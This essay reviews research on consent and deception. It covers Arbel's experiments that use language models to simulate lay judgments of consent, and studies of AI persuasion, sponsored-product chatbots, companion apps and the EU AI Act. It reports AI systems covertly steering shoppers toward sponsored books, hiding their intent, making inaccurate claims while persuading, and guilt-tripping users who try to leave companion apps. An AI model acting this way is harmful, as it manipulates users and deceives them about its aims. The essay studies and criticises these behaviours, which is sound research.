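Asking a model outright whether a deceived person consents would reveal little about ordinary judgments. Its training data include court opinions and legal scholarship, so it may repeat them. Arbel also worries about *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to give the answer the user seems to want. A model given two stories side by side, each with a different lie, may infer that the questioner expects different ratings.

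Arbel solves this by treating every session with a model as a separate subject and randomly assigning it one version of a story, as a psychologist would do with people. A model accessed through a programming interface normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it cannot adjust its rating of one lie to fit its rating of the other.

Arbel told the model to play a particular person to make the simulated subjects more varied. One persona, Mary Alvarez, is a 61-year-old Hispanic Protestant woman who has a high school education and an IQ of 102 and leans Democrat. The model had to answer as she would. Arbel also ran each experiment without personas to see what difference they made.

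He tested eight models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2, Mistral Medium and Qwen 3 Max. Their developers have since released newer models. He calls a model *aligned* with human judgment if its ratings move in the same direction as people's when the story changes. He chose this standard because a 6 from a model may not mean the same thing as a 6 from a person.

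### The bicycle and the camera

Arbel's consent experiment used the shopping story from Sommers's Study 5. In the story, a salesperson either passes off a camera as a bicycle (the essential lie) or falsely says that a purchase will count towards a trip (the material lie).

Arbel created 202 personas and randomly assigned each of them one version. Every model judged each persona's version twice, once playing the persona and once without it, which produced 3,232 judgments. In each judgment, the model rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed that there was consent and how much the lie mattered to the customer.

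When the models played personas, seven of the eight rated the material lie as mattering more to the customer, and seven saw more consent after it. Human respondents had shown the same odd pattern, judging that the lie that mattered more did less damage to consent. The table gives the average ratings pooled across all eight models, with differences calculated from unrounded averages.

| | Essential lie | Material lie | Difference |
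|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 | 1.04 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 | 0.35 |
| How much the lie mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 | 0.85 |
| How much the lie mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 | 1.40 |

Arbel reports that seven matches out of eight would be unlikely by chance (p = .035). This figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only results that agree with people. A two-sided test would give about .07. Both tests treat the models as independent, but companies train their models on much of the same text. The pooled ratings are better evidence that the difference in consent is real, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.50, which excludes zero.

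Models that failed to match people mostly rated consent about the same after either lie. In one set of runs, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated consent 0.10 *lower* after the material lie, a difference that could easily be chance. It still judged that this lie mattered far more to the customer.

### The same order at a different level

The midpoint of the scale is 4. On average, people leaned slightly towards saying the customer had not consented when the camera was supposed to be a bicycle, and towards saying he had consented when the lie was about the trip. The models rated both cases near the bottom of the scale. Like people, they rated consent lower for the bicycle lie, but they also judged that the customer had not consented when the lie was about the trip.

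Arbel's definition of alignment requires only that a model match the order of people's ratings, which it can do without matching their level. Two teachers can rank a class's essays in the same order while one passes nearly everybody and the other fails nearly everybody, so the ranking alone doesn't tell a student whether she passed.

His reason for this choice is sensible up to a point, since models may use a scale differently from people. But a rating below 4, the middle of this scale, means disagreement with the statement that there was consent, so the fall from 4.72 to 2.42 moves the average from agreement to disagreement.

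Arbel's results suggest that no single correction, such as adding two points to every rating, would make the models' ratings match people's. The difference in consent was only a third as large for the models as for people, while the difference in how much the lies mattered was larger for the models. The models also exaggerated differences in his experiment on negligence, which used a 21-point scale. People judged someone who skipped a safety precaution about 5 points more harshly if nearly everyone else takes it than if few do. For the models, the difference was 9.7 points. Judgments also varied with how much the precaution cost, by 1.1 points for people, which could have been due to chance, and by 4.4 points for the models.

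Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem either. Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence. On consent, Grok-4-Fast came closest when the models played personas, and GPT-5 Chat came closest when they did not. The consent ranking also ignores how high the ratings were, because Arbel compared models with people only on the gap between their ratings for the two lies. A model could get a perfect score while rating consent much lower than people do in both cases.

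Arbel accepts that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. This is enough for some of the uses he has in mind. A regulator choosing between two warning labels, for example, only needs to know which one people find clearer. It is not enough for an AI system deciding whether its user consented, because the system has only one conversation to judge and no other to compare it with.

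### Why the models saw so little consent

Arbel suggests that the low ratings come from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and avoid harm. Developers want their models to hold firm ethical boundaries, and a model trained this way may be reluctant to call anything involving a lie consensual. He presents this as speculation and says his experiment cannot identify the cause. Later in the article he is less careful and labels the effect "safety alignment". He also describes the models' consent ratings as squeezed towards the middle of the scale, but 2.08 and 2.42 are close to the bottom.

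Role-playing made some answers less extreme but did not bring the models' consent ratings up to human levels. Without personas, the models gave the material lie the maximum rating for importance about 73 percent of the time. With personas, they did so about 42 percent of the time. If post-training is responsible for the low consent ratings, then telling a model to answer as Mary Alvarez does not undo its effect. Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving the same story to a model before and after post-training, as Arbel recommends for future work.

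The wording of the question might also affect the overall level of the consent ratings. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models' answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether a question was framed for a "yes" or a "no", while people's answers did not. Because both versions of the story use the same question, a bias like this could lower every consent rating without changing their order. Asking half the sessions whether they agree that there was *no* consent would be one way to check.

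### Lay thinking or legal doctrine

Arbel says that legal doctrine predicts the opposite order of ratings, because a lie that matters more to the victim should do more damage to consent. He concludes that the models must have learned from the way ordinary people talk and not from law books.

He is right about the canonical view, at least as Dougherty defends it, because only the lie about the trip concealed a deal-breaker. But the law also distinguishes fraud in the factum from fraud in the inducement, and that distinction predicts the order Arbel found, since only the lie about the camera concerns what the customer is buying. Sommers describes a "remarkable parallel" between this distinction and her respondents' judgments.

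Arbel cites a version of the rule in a footnote. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, consent is ineffective if someone obtained it by misrepresenting the "essential character" of the conduct. A model could have learned the order from this rule and the many cases that apply it, even if it had learned nothing from ordinary conversation.

Arbel could reply that the shopping story is about a sale, and that contract law treats the two lies more alike. The same footnote cites the rule that a fraudulent or material misrepresentation makes a contract voidable. A model that relied only on this rule would presumably let the customer cancel in both versions. So legal texts do not clearly support one answer, and the small difference the models showed is compatible with several mixtures of legal and lay sources.

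The order may not depend on either source. Anyone who can follow the story can see, as Sommers's respondents could, that the customer did not agree to buy a camera, whatever they think about deception.

Another possibility is that the models learned about the experiment in training. Sommers's article may well be in their training data, since it is free to read on the *Yale Law Journal*'s website, and its introduction summarizes the main findings. Arbel argues that random assignment protects against memorized answers, because no session contains information about the version used in another. But a model doesn't need that information if it has learned that people see less consent after essential lies. It can lower its rating whenever it detects such a lie. The low level of the ratings is some evidence against this explanation, since a model repeating Sommers's results should also have rated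 consent above the midpoint for the material lie. It might have learned her conclusion without her numbers, though, and Arbel concedes that he cannot rule out such leakage.

The level of the models' ratings also counts against his conclusion. Sommers's most striking finding was that most people think consent survives many lies, and the models did not reproduce it. Their low rating for the material lie is closer to what most philosophers and lawyers would say about a customer who bought something because of a lie.

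New stories could separate these explanations if ordinary people and the factum doctrine disagreed about them. They could be modeled on Sommers's two patients, Marvin and Sophia. Both patients' surgeons lied about insurance, which is fraud in the inducement, but respondents saw much more consent in Marvin's case. A model that relied on the doctrine should treat such patients alike, whereas one that had learned how ordinary people judge should reproduce the difference, even in stories that have never been published.

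### The fee in the fine print

Arbel's remaining experiment addresses the level directly, using Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's story about William and the hidden fee. Laypeople and legally trained people had rated the story differently, so Arbel could test which group the models resembled.

All eight models rated it more likely that a court would enforce the fee than that the customer had consented to it, and they rated fairness lowest. Laypeople, lawyers and law students had all put the three in the same order, so the order doesn't show which group's judgments the models match.

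Arbel therefore compared the ratings themselves, treating each group's three averages as the coordinates of a point and measuring how far each model's point was from the two human ones. With personas, five of the eight models were nearer to laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were nearer to the legally trained group. Chance alone would put at least five of eight models nearer to laypeople about 36 percent of the time, so this result does not show that models' ratings are generally closer to laypeople's.

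Results on the separate questions were more mixed. The models' average was close to that of laypeople on what a court would do, clearly lower on fairness, and about halfway between the two groups on consent. Adding personas moved six of the eight models towards laypeople by roughly 0.3 points on each question, which is at the edge of statistical significance. Arbel gives the number of simulated respondents in this experiment as 127 in the text but 423 in a footnote.

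The consent ratings here raise a problem for his explanation of the shopping results. The midpoint between the two groups is a little above 4, far higher than the models' 2.42 after the lie about the trip. People rated the two cases nearly the same, 4.8 for the fee and 4.72 for the trip. If post-training made models strict about consent whenever somebody lies, both of the models' ratings should have been low. The signature or the wording may explain the difference, since one question was about consent to a fee and the other about whether there was consent at all. Either way, the gap between models and people varied even between two stories about dishonest sellers.

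### Tests on other moral and legal questions

Earlier models had also ranked cases in the same order as people but given ratings that were higher or lower overall. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In one of them, subjects decided whether deceiving someone would be forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In a typical story, a woman recovering from a heart attack asks her sister whether her son is well. He has broken his leg, and the sister knows that hearing this now would kill the woman. Most people said the sister was obliged to deceive her.

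Across nine such stories, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96. But in all three stories where a lie seemed morally necessary, GPT-4 chose "obligatory" less often than people did. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have steered the model against deception. This fits Arbel's speculation about post-training, although neither study tested this explanation.

GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time in six of the nine stories, whereas 10 to 40 percent of people disagreed with the majority. Respondents were sharply divided over whether Allison, whose partner lied about having HIV, had consented, so a hundred identical answers from a model in a case like hers would misleadingly make the question look settled.

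One of the eight experiments in *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* was about consent. Almeida and colleagues based it on Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's work on whether consent requires people to use their capacity to decide or only to have it, and they generated 200 responses from each model. According to an unsigned online summary of the study, all the models differed significantly from people, but the summary does not specify whether they were stricter, as Arbel's models were, or more lenient.

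The best-known evidence that models share human moral judgments has the same limitation as Arbel's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5's ratings with people's on 464 moral scenarios, and Arbel reports a correlation of 0.95. A correlation this high means that the model usually gave its worst ratings to the acts people rated worst, but it would be just as high if the model had rated every act two points more harshly.

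Some studies of decisions have found less agreement between models and people. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, report a "pronounced mismatch" between GPT's decisions and people's in trolley problems, where one must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested whether models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could reproduce jurors' reasoning, and concluded that for now they cannot. Neither study was about consent, but a verdict on consent is also a decision, so these results are a reason not to rely on high correlations.

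The choice of model also affects the judgments. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) cites a repetition of the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey about moral dilemmas, in which models' judgments varied substantially with their design and training. It criticizes researchers for treating models as substitutes for human participants. A company that used a model to decide whether its customers had consented might get different verdicts after upgrading the model, even if the customers and their agreements stayed the same.

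### Judging a story and judging one's own conduct

In Arbel's experiments, the model judges how other people behave in stories. The shopping story states that the salesperson's claim is false and makes clear what the customer wants. An AI system judging its own influence would have to work out both. Suppose a shopping assistant misreads the rules of an offer and tells a user that a purchase will count towards a free trip. Nobody tells the assistant about its mistake, and the user may never have mentioned that the trip is her only reason for buying. Even if the assistant judged lies in stories as strictly as possible, it could still see nothing wrong with this sale.

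Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience*, offers weak evidence that models respond differently when a story does not spell out the moral problem. He gave six recent models scenarios in nine languages about problems such as bribery and tax evasion. The models' judgments varied more across languages when scenarios only hinted at corrupt or failing institutions than they did on ordinary personal dilemmas. When scenarios named the problem openly, there was no clear increase over those dilemmas, but the direct comparison between hints and open statements was not statistically significant. Powdthavee suggests that explicit cues trigger a uniform response that models learned in post-training. If he is right, a model that is strict about a story containing the word "falsely" may be less strict about a conversation in which nobody uses it.

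Asking a model why it said what it did can't settle the matter either. Almeida and colleagues note that models have no special insight into their own workings and that their explanations of their reasoning are unreliable. Suppose an assistant mentions a discount before the cancellation fee. It might do so because the discount matters more to this user, or because the seller instructed it to close the sale. The transcript doesn't show which reason applies, and the assistant's own explanation may be wrong.

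The assistant's task may also depend on the outcome. When a model plays Mary Alvarez, its task doesn't depend on whether it decides that the customer consented. The model in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues had instructions to persuade participants to take one side, and if it also had to decide whether they had freely agreed, it would be judging its own success. Arbel wants courts to use models only as an aid, and to disclose the model and the prompt so that both parties can challenge them. A user in the middle of a conversation can't challenge either if she doesn't know that the system is judging whether she consented.

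## Studies of people who are themselves pressed or persuaded

The survey respondents and language models that judged Ellen, Marvin and William did so from outside and knew who was lying. Someone in a real conversation usually doesn't know that, but she does know how hard it feels to say no, which an onlooker can only imagine.

### Asking for an unlocked phone

Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, compared people who faced an intrusive request with people who only imagined it. In two laboratory studies, an experimenter asked 209 participants to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take the phones out of the room "to check for some things". Another 194 participants read about the same request and predicted how they and a reasonable person would respond. All participants were students at an American university.

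In the first study, 100 of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones did so. Among those who merely imagined being asked, 28 percent said they would comply, and 14 percent said a reasonable person would. The people who were actually asked reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel (3.3 versus 4.1 on a 7-point scale). This gap was much smaller than the gap in behavior, so the people who complied did not all feel helpless.

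In the second study, the experimenter told half the participants that they had a right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or their pay. Most of them understood this, but 83 percent of those who faced the request still complied, compared with 90 percent of those who had not been told. With only about fifty people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, but the study could also have missed a modest real effect. The notice also did not make people feel significantly freer to refuse. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information. Refusing implies that the other person is asking for something improper, and most people would rather avoid that awkwardness.

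In a later article, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns found much the same gap, with 92 percent complying and 27 percent predicting that they would. They found it again when the experimenter asked to search people's bags, when they recruited a more representative sample, and when they paid participants for accurate predictions. Police records suggest that the gap also exists outside the laboratory. Over six months in 2006, the Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Online participants offered a bonus for accuracy guessed, on average, that about 65 percent had agreed.

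These results are a reason to be careful with the judgments in the vignette studies. Some respondents who thought Johnny had consented to the police search may have assumed he could easily refuse. If they had felt the pressure Johnny would have felt, they might have rated his consent lower, since people saw much less consent when Kevin pressured Ann. But this is an inference, because Sommers and Bohns did not ask anyone whether handing over a phone counted as consent.

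Their experiments are about pressure rather than deception. The search was a pretense, since the experimenter only waited outside for five seconds and brought the phone back. But people who imagined the request read the same false reason for it, so that reason cannot explain why they expected to refuse.

Deception probably affects the deceived person's point of view differently from an onlooker's. The psychologist Vanessa Bohns argues in Behavioral Scientist's *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent* that psychologists should study whether people feel they have consented, as well as whether their consent is legally valid. On her account, a person feels that she has consented if she believes she is competent to decide, adequately informed and free to refuse. A person under pressure may notice that she is not free to refuse. A deceived person believes she is adequately informed,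 so she feels that she has consented until she learns the truth. Asking people how free they felt could therefore reveal pressure that onlookers miss, but it would not reveal a lie they still believe.

### How much persuasion depends on false claims

Experiments on AI persuasion show how much difference false statements make when an AI tries to change someone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, without telling them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. In the first two, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters,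 who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, raised it by about 8 points.

The AI systems seem to have done better mainly because they said more, making about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to messages of human length, sent at human speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against an AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Within conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

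The same group had tested the role of accuracy more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They then used another model to check 466,769 of the resulting claims, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

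The most persuasive settings were often the least accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, which made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. But when one version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to supply many facts apparently leads it to make more false claims.

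This does not show that the false claims caused the persuasion. To test that, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. The model became slightly less persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. Across all conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of whatever makes a model persuasive than a cause of the persuasion. However, the test with fabricated information was weak, because the instruction raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

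Even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, a model can still tell a user many of them. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30 percent of these were inaccurate, which is six or seven per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. If a user changes her mind after hearing that many false claims, nobody can tell from the transcript whether she would have done so without them, because true claims might have persuaded her just as well.

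Outright falsehood mattered even less in a study of shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books.

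The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, tailored their descriptions to the participant, and gave the other books warnings and short, flat descriptions. The more unevenly a chatbot distributed warnings and flat descriptions, the more likely the participant was to pick a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues point out that the chatbots chose their own tactics, so participants who were easier to persuade may have prompted more of these tactics.

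The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's extra enthusiasm for them reflected no difference in quality. A reader who relied on its tone would have been misled about which book was better, even if every statement, such as a warning that a novel starts slowly, was true. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as an example of persuasion that may not be clearly either rational argument or manipulation.

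### Noticing the influence

In the political experiments, participants mostly could not tell when their partner was misleading them, so their complaints would not be a reliable safeguard. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the proportion of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

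Salvi and colleagues measured detection in five versions of their shopping task, each with about 400 participants. In the table, detection is the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no bias counted as zero. The last column concerns participants' choice between the book and one dollar, which they made before the researchers explained the experiment and again afterwards.

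| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection | Change in the share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuading, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
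| Chatbot persuading and hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, whether on a search page or in a chat, but active persuasion more than doubled the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. Only 22 percent of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and they were usually right about which books it had promoted. The chatbot that hid its intent persuaded fewer people, but its persuasion was also harder to notice.

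The warning and the labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by only about 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The notice in the phone study also did not reliably change what people did. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies a promoted product without revealing that the chatbot's descriptions are part of the promotion. Participants may have known which books were sponsored and still taken the chatbot's warnings about the other books as honest advice.

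The explanation after the experiment was more specific, identifying the sponsored books and describing the study's purpose. Few participants reversed their choice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, since participants stood by their books about as often as people whom nobody had actively persuaded. They call the 5-point drop modest, but only 30 to 39 percent had initially preferred the book to the dollar, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them.

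The choice was also a poor way to object. Participants could give up the book for a dollar, but they could not exchange it for the book they would have picked without the chatbot. Someone could resent the steering and still think a novel worth more than a dollar. According to a philosophical account that Jones and Bergen adopt, a manipulated person who is aware of any influence feels "played" when she reflects on her decision. To test for that feeling, researchers would have to ask about it directly or offer participants their original range of choices again.

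### Saying goodbye to a companion app

People notice some tactics much more readily than others. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps and end each conversation with a stock farewell. One app, a wellness service called Flourish, never tried to keep the user from leaving. On the other five, two coders classified 37 percent of the replies to the farewell as emotionally manipulative. Some of these replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

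To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. In the control group, the chatbot wished them well, and participants stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. In another group, it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," and participants stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages on average. Replies that expressed neediness, demanded an answer or described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm also kept people longer, though less effectively.

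De Freitas and colleagues measured enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger to see which explained the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, since some stayed just long enough to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment and guilt did not account for the extra engagement. Feelings reported afterwards cannot prove what caused the behavior, but what people wrote in the conversations supports the conclusion that they were not staying for enjoyment. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 percent said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one, whose chatbot kept pleading with her not to go, reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

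The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so they partly created the wish to leave. People who enjoy a companion app may be more willing to stay, and people attached to one may find it harder to leave. Still, an app's owner who saw only the extra minutes and messages would interpret them as interest, even though most of these participants had plainly said they wanted to stop.

Participants objected most to the crudest tactics. Of those who kept writing after the chatbot "grabbed" them by the arm, 33 percent reacted negatively, and some called it creepy or threatening. Of those who kept writing after it promised one more thing, only 4 percent reacted negatively, though this tactic kept people in the conversation longest. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app,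 especially when the chatbot was coercive or needy. A developer who removed the tactics that drew complaints would therefore start with the arm-grabbing, and might keep the promise of one more thing even though it was the most effective.

### Satisfaction ratings

Companies often judge a product by customer satisfaction. In the shopping experiments, participants who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page, including the group in which 61 percent chose a sponsored book. They seem to have liked talking to a chatbot. The comparison doesn't show that they enjoyed being steered, because participants whose chatbot merely listed sponsored books first were also more satisfied than those who used the search page. Their satisfaction didn't make them more confident that the book would suit them, or more likely to say they would read it.

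Approval was a worse guide when money was involved. In the last of the experiments they published in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a one-pound bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and some had a chat on a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

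This result means that we should expect a very persuasive system to get a high rating whether or not its methods are fair. It doesn't show that the AI manipulated anyone. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly a harm.

Participants were also bad at identifying how the AI had persuaded them. They rated it higher than the fundraisers on all seven tactics in the survey, including stirring up emotion, making people anticipate regret and working up from small commitments to larger ones. Its instructions covered only one of the seven, giving information about what donations achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, rather than the tactics the AI used.

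Approval is a weak signal, which matters for how developers train models. De Freitas and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to training on users' preferences, and warn that flattery can make people more satisfied in the short run while distorting their beliefs. In the political experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change a participant's opinion most, then used it to choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. For the two open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody told the models to be less accurate. The training signal was opinion change rather than approval, but neither signal penalizes a false claim that the user believes.

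### Agreement, approval and silence as evidence

A user's silence is evidence against manipulation only to the extent that people are more likely to stay silent when nobody has manipulated them. We can roughly estimate this difference from the shopping experiments. About 78 percent of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported no bias, as did 85 percent of those who talked to the one that hid its intent. The published figures imply that about 90 percent reported no bias when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first.

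Suppose half of all shopping assistants persuade users and hide it, as in the experiment, and the other half only list sponsored products first. Before a user says anything, there is a 50 percent chance that her assistant is one that persuades. If she finishes shopping and reports no bias, the chance falls to about 49 percent, or to about 46 percent if the persuading assistants don't try to hide it. A report of bias is more informative, raising the chance to about 60 percent if the persuasion is hidden and 70 percent if it isn't.

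Participants chose a sponsored book far more often when a chatbot was persuading them, so a user's acceptance of a promoted product is some evidence that the assistant was persuading her, though a company might hope it showed the opposite. On the same assumptions, her choice raises the chance from 50 to about 70 percent that the assistant was openly persuading her.

These figures come from one session with one kind of product, and they count all the persuasion in the experiment as worrying. An assistant that recommended a book because it suited the reader would also get more people to accept it, and its users would have nothing to report. Users may also become more suspicious as commercial chatbots become familiar. But their silence would be good evidence only if they became much better at detecting persuasion.

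Asking users again later would be of limited help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments five to ten months afterwards, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. People return to their earlier opinions after honest arguments as well as misleading ones, so a user's changing her mind back does not show that anyone manipulated her.

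An objection deserves more weight than the lack of one, particularly when the user knows what the system was trying to do. If a user repeatedly tries to leave, that is evidence of pressure even if she stays and remains polite. Without such signs, her agreement, approval or silence is little evidence of the methods that produced it. Salvi and colleagues knew which participants a chatbot was meant to steer because they had written its instructions. They could measure how well it succeeded by comparing those participants with others who had chosen from the same catalog without the chatbot.

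## What laws and AI developers' published rules require

Regulators and AI developers have mostly written rules that depend on how an AI system influences a user and what is likely to follow, rather than on whether she agreed. Where consent does count, it is mainly consent she gave in advance to the method of influence, knowing what it was.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must distort people's behavior, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine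 for a company is 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The article makes no exception for people who agreed to what happened. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), all the conditions must be met at once, and a plausible causal chain must link the technique to the distorted behavior and that behavior to the harm. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are high. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

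The Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques. The guidelines define a manipulative technique as one that is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aims to, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A person may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

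The EU's AI Act can apply to manipulation that no human intended, such as guilt trips an algorithm has learned to use. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because its training data contain many instances of manipulation, or because human reviewers rate manipulative answers more highly.

The Commission would not normally call it a deceptive technique when a chatbot invents a fact by accident, provided that the company warned users about such errors, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The shopping assistant that misread the rules of an offer would therefore probably fall outside the ban.

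The models that Hackenburg and colleagues instructed to persuade people with facts are harder to classify. They made more false claims than usual, and the Commission says that a system may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance. But if the falsehoods were only a by-product, as the researchers suspect, a company could argue that they were incidental.

### Whether the decision was informed

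Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act contains something like a deal-breaker test, since its ban applies only if a person is led to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Dougherty would require nothing more, but under the Act her ability to make an informed decision must also be appreciably impaired, which the European Commission interprets as substantially reduced. To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits and, where relevant, how the AI system may be affecting her behavior.

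Most of Sommers's respondents thought Marvin consented to his ankle operation even though his doctor had lied about the insurance. Under the Commission's definition, his decision was not well informed, because he was wrong about a major cost. An AI system that told him the same lie could meet this part of the test even if most people would say he consented.

Following EU consumer law, the Commission considers it enough that a technique is likely to change the mind of the average member of the group it reaches, so authorities do not have to prove that it changed a particular person's mind. In that law, the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Because this is a legal benchmark, no fixed percentage of people has to fall for the technique, although the Commission advises authorities to use behavioral research. In 2024, the Court of Justice accepted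 in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. When a system tailors its messages to one user, authorities may instead examine the effect on that user.

An authority could therefore rely on an experiment like the one by Salvi and colleagues instead of working out from a transcript what one user would otherwise have done.

### Significant harm

The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday cases. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission judges its significance by how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or builds up over time. A chatbot that sells fraudulent products and causes large losses would qualify. So might a companion app that makes users so emotionally dependent that some become suicidal.

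The chatbot that steered shoppers to sponsored e-books almost certainly would not qualify, because buying an unwanted novel is not a significant harm. Its owner might still break the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading and aggressive practices that can cause consumers to make purchases they would not otherwise make. The Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead consumers if a seller presents it in a distorting way. Praising the sponsored books while giving true but selective warnings about the others could fall under that rule.

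In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, and they experience some discomfort and stress. The Commission does not consider this significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission does not say whether the smokers agreed to subliminal messages. The Act can thus allow hidden influence because it benefits people, rather than because they consented to it.

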